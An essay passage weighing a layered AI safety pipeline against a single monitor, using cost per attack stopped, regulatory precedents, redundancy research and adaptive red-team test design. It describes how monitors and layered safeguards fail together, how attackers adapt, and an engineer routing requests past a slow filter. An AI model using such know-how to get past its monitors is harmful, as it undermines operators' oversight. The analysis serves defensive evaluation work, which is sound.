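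Drug regulators consider two margins for how much worse a new drug may be than the existing one, and apply the narrower, as *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains. One is the loss that would still preserve a fixed share of the existing drug's benefit, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss that doctors would accept. Preserving only half the benefit would be far too lenient for a safety system. If the pipeline stops 94 of 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed, a replacement could stop 47 and pass. The margin therefore has to be based on the harm that the extra misses would do.

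A series of replacements can also lose a lot of safety in small steps. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, calls this "bio-creep". If an operator simplifies a system five times and each version adds just under one percentage point to the miss rate, that rate can rise from 6% to nearly 11% even though every version passed its test. Comparing each new version with the original pipeline prevents this. The test should also include a deliberately weakened system, because if the attacks are too easy, every replacement will look acceptable.

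### What each stopped attack costs

The example equalised the compute per request but not the upkeep. Suppose the pipeline needs $400,000 more a year in engineers' time and the service faces 2,000 attacks a year. One point then amounts to 20 attacks, and each extra attack stopped costs

$400,000/20 = $20,000

The interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so this price could be anywhere from about $12,000 to about $70,000 per attack.

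The operator can compare this price with the harm a successful attack does. The pipeline is a bad purchase if such an attack typically leads to $2,000 of fraud, and probably a good one if it leads to $50,000. Only attacks that would have done harm should count. If three-quarters of the extra attacks stopped would have failed anyway, perhaps because the protected model would have refused, the price per harmful attack stopped rises to $80,000.

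The number of failures can depend as much on how failure is defined as on the system being tested. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates incidents by multiplying failure rates by the volume of use, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest includes only harmful outputs, the next adds answers that should have been refusals, and the widest also adds gibberish. One model failed to refuse in 14.14% of its outputs and another produced gibberish in 6.10%, so how the two compare depends strongly on the definition.

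The other comparison is with spending the same $400,000 on the simple system. If a year of labelling attacks and improving the monitor reduced its miss rate from 7% to 5.5%, the simple system would stop 30 more attacks at about $13,000 each and outperform the pipeline. If the work only reduced the rate to 6.8%, it would stop four more attacks at $100,000 each, and the pipeline would be the better use of the money.

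This comparison assumes that a developer who drops the pipeline would spend the savings on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when developers behave this way. In the model, a developer gives up a limited amount of usefulness for safety and picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. The essay describes this as realistic for a developer who takes the risks seriously but is under pressure from a competitor. It can also fit a less concerned developer whose safety-minded staff can win concessions up to some total loss of usefulness and choose which ones. In either case, cost per attack stopped is the right measure, and a $20,000 pipeline should be compared with every other safety measure the company could fund.

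The model no longer applies when the pressure comes from regulators, outside assessors or a public with different priorities. The company then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them, and a pipeline with several visible layers may do that better than one well-tuned monitor. If the company drops the pipeline, the $400,000 may go to something other than safety. An outside safety advocate would then have to compare the pipeline with no extra spending at all, and a one-point gain might well be worth defending. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur as AI becomes more dangerous, and suggests judging proposals by their political feasibility when the pressure comes from outside. It also prefers techniques that outsiders can check, which could favour the simpler system.

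### Simplicity as the default

People who favour simplicity argue that tests measure a pipeline with every component working. Suppose a pipeline has five components and each fails unnoticed on 1% of days, so at least one is broken on 4.9% of days. If the pipeline misses 30% of attacks on those days and 6% on the rest, its average miss rate is 7.2%, slightly worse than a simple system's 7%. But if the simple system's one monitor also failed unnoticed on 1% of days and let everything through, its average would rise to 7.9%. The simple system does better here only if its faults are much easier to notice, which seems likely but needs checking.

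Extra components also make failures harder to explain. When an attack gets past a single monitor, an engineer can read one prompt and one score. When a pipeline fails, the cause could be the filter, a threshold, the critic's output or how the judge used that output. Each new version of the protected model can also make any of these parts less effective, so a gain measured in January may be gone by June, while the pipeline still needs maintenance.

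According to research on physical security, safeguards also affect one another. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could increase the danger. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons: one event can disable all the backups at once, people check less carefully when others are checking too, and those who feel protected take more risks. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman adds that conscientious workers get around any measure that stops them doing their jobs. With a language model, for example, an engineer might route urgent requests past a slow filter.

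On this view, the burden of proof should fall on the pipeline's advocates. Nobody measures all of its hidden drawbacks, so a gain just above the smallest worthwhile gain is probably too small to make up for them.

### Redundancy where one miss is too many

Those who favour extra layers reply that an average gives every attack the same weight. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 attacks each year seek help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The pipeline stops all 20 of these and the simple system stops ten. The ten it misses add only half a percentage point to its overall miss rate. The pipeline's upkeep then costs $40,000 per weapons attack stopped, which few people would call excessive. A test with 2,350 attacks would include about 24 of this kind. If the pipeline stopped all of them and the simple system stopped 12, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance but easy to miss in the overall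 score. Experimenters should choose a group this important before the test and include extra examples of it.

British safety law offers a precedent for accepting costs above the expected benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, requires employers to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over 25 years, the expected benefit of removing this risk is £9,283 at 2003 values. Because the consequences are so severe, the company might still have to spend about £93,000, ten times as much. HSE's rules of thumb put this multiple at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

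If the average successful attack does $5,000 of harm, the pipeline's cost of $20,000 per prevented attack is four times the benefit. An operator would reject the pipeline under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, or under a rule that requires safety measures costing up to 3 times their benefit, but would have to keep it if the limit were 10 times. HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis can't justify dropping established good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. An operator who followed this rule would need a very small non-inferiority margin to retire a pipeline.

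*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) responds to Sagan, who illustrated the problem of careless checking with a model in which each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds if a guard working alone is 75% effective.

| Effect of each added guard on everyone's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
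|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Whether a fourth guard helps depends on small changes in the assumption, so Bunn recommends measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. He also objects to measuring effectiveness against an unspecified threat. A larger force may add little against three intruders but be essential against ten. Similarly, a layer that adds one point against ordinary misuse may add much more against a well-funded attacker. An operator should therefore state which attacker the system must withstand before judging the layer unnecessary.

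### Severity, shared failures and adaptive attackers

Much of this disagreement is about how severe a successful attack would be. If one in 10,000 successful attacks causes $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100,000 per attack, and the pipeline is cheap at $20,000. If only one in a million does, the expected harm is $1,000 and the pipeline is expensive. Nobody can measure such a rate directly, so two reasonable operators can choose differently after seeing the same test. Operators also need stronger evidence when failures are more severe. Kaur calculates that it takes 915 trials without a failure to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, if the two rates seem equally likely beforehand and deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 92,000.

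How to read a small gain also depends on whether the layers fail together. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten techniques each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But a 0.1% chance of a shared cause that defeats them all would make joint failure about ten million times as likely.

Testing layers separately can't settle how much each one adds to the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that experimenters tend to confuse: whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard, whether the safeguards fail on the same prompt, and what an attacker achieves against the whole system. None of these reliably predicts the others. In their tests, estimates based on the individual safeguards overstated the full system's protection in every comparison precise enough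 to tell. An operator who wants to know what a layer adds should therefore have people attack the complete system with and without that layer.

The one-point gain may also depend on the attacks being fixed. Defences that looked strong against a stored set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers could adapt. A fixed set can favour the pipeline if its developers tuned it on similar attacks, or either system if the attackers wrote their prompts against the other. The gap can also widen when the attacker has more tries, as it did for Coalson and Hong's training defence.

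A fair test gives attackers the same harmful goals, knowledge of the design, amount of practice and pay for success with each system. Each attacker can work on both systems, with half starting on the pipeline and half on the simple system, so that differences in skill and the benefit of practice largely cancel out.

An attacker's effort needs more than one measure. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing robustness, records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the arithmetic operations an attack uses. It also separates the work of finding an attack from the work of sampling answers until one is harmful. These measures can give different results when the systems differ in speed. If the pipeline takes three times as long to reply, an attacker with ten hours may get only a third as many tries against it. This helps if real attackers are short of time, but not if they can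 run many accounts at once. Reporting results at both equal time and equal queries shows whether the pipeline's advantage comes only from its slower replies.

The skill of the attackers matters more than the number of prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that breaks a dangerous system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the system being tested, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 results without a failure to lower the odds as much using a fixed set of prompts on which a dangerous system fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. To know that a campaign is this good, experimenters have to test it on a system with a known weakness and on one believed to be sound, because attackers who break everything can't show which system is safer.

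Tests against adaptive attackers are expensive. If attackers break the simple system in 40% of campaigns and the pipeline in 30%, detecting the difference takes about 350 separate campaigns against each. At ten hours per campaign and $100 an hour, that is about $700,000, more than the pipeline's extra upkeep costs over a year and a half. Recording how long each attacker needs, instead of only whether they succeed, gets more information from the same hours. Many operators will still get an inconclusive result, and their choice will then depend on how much harm a single miss could do.
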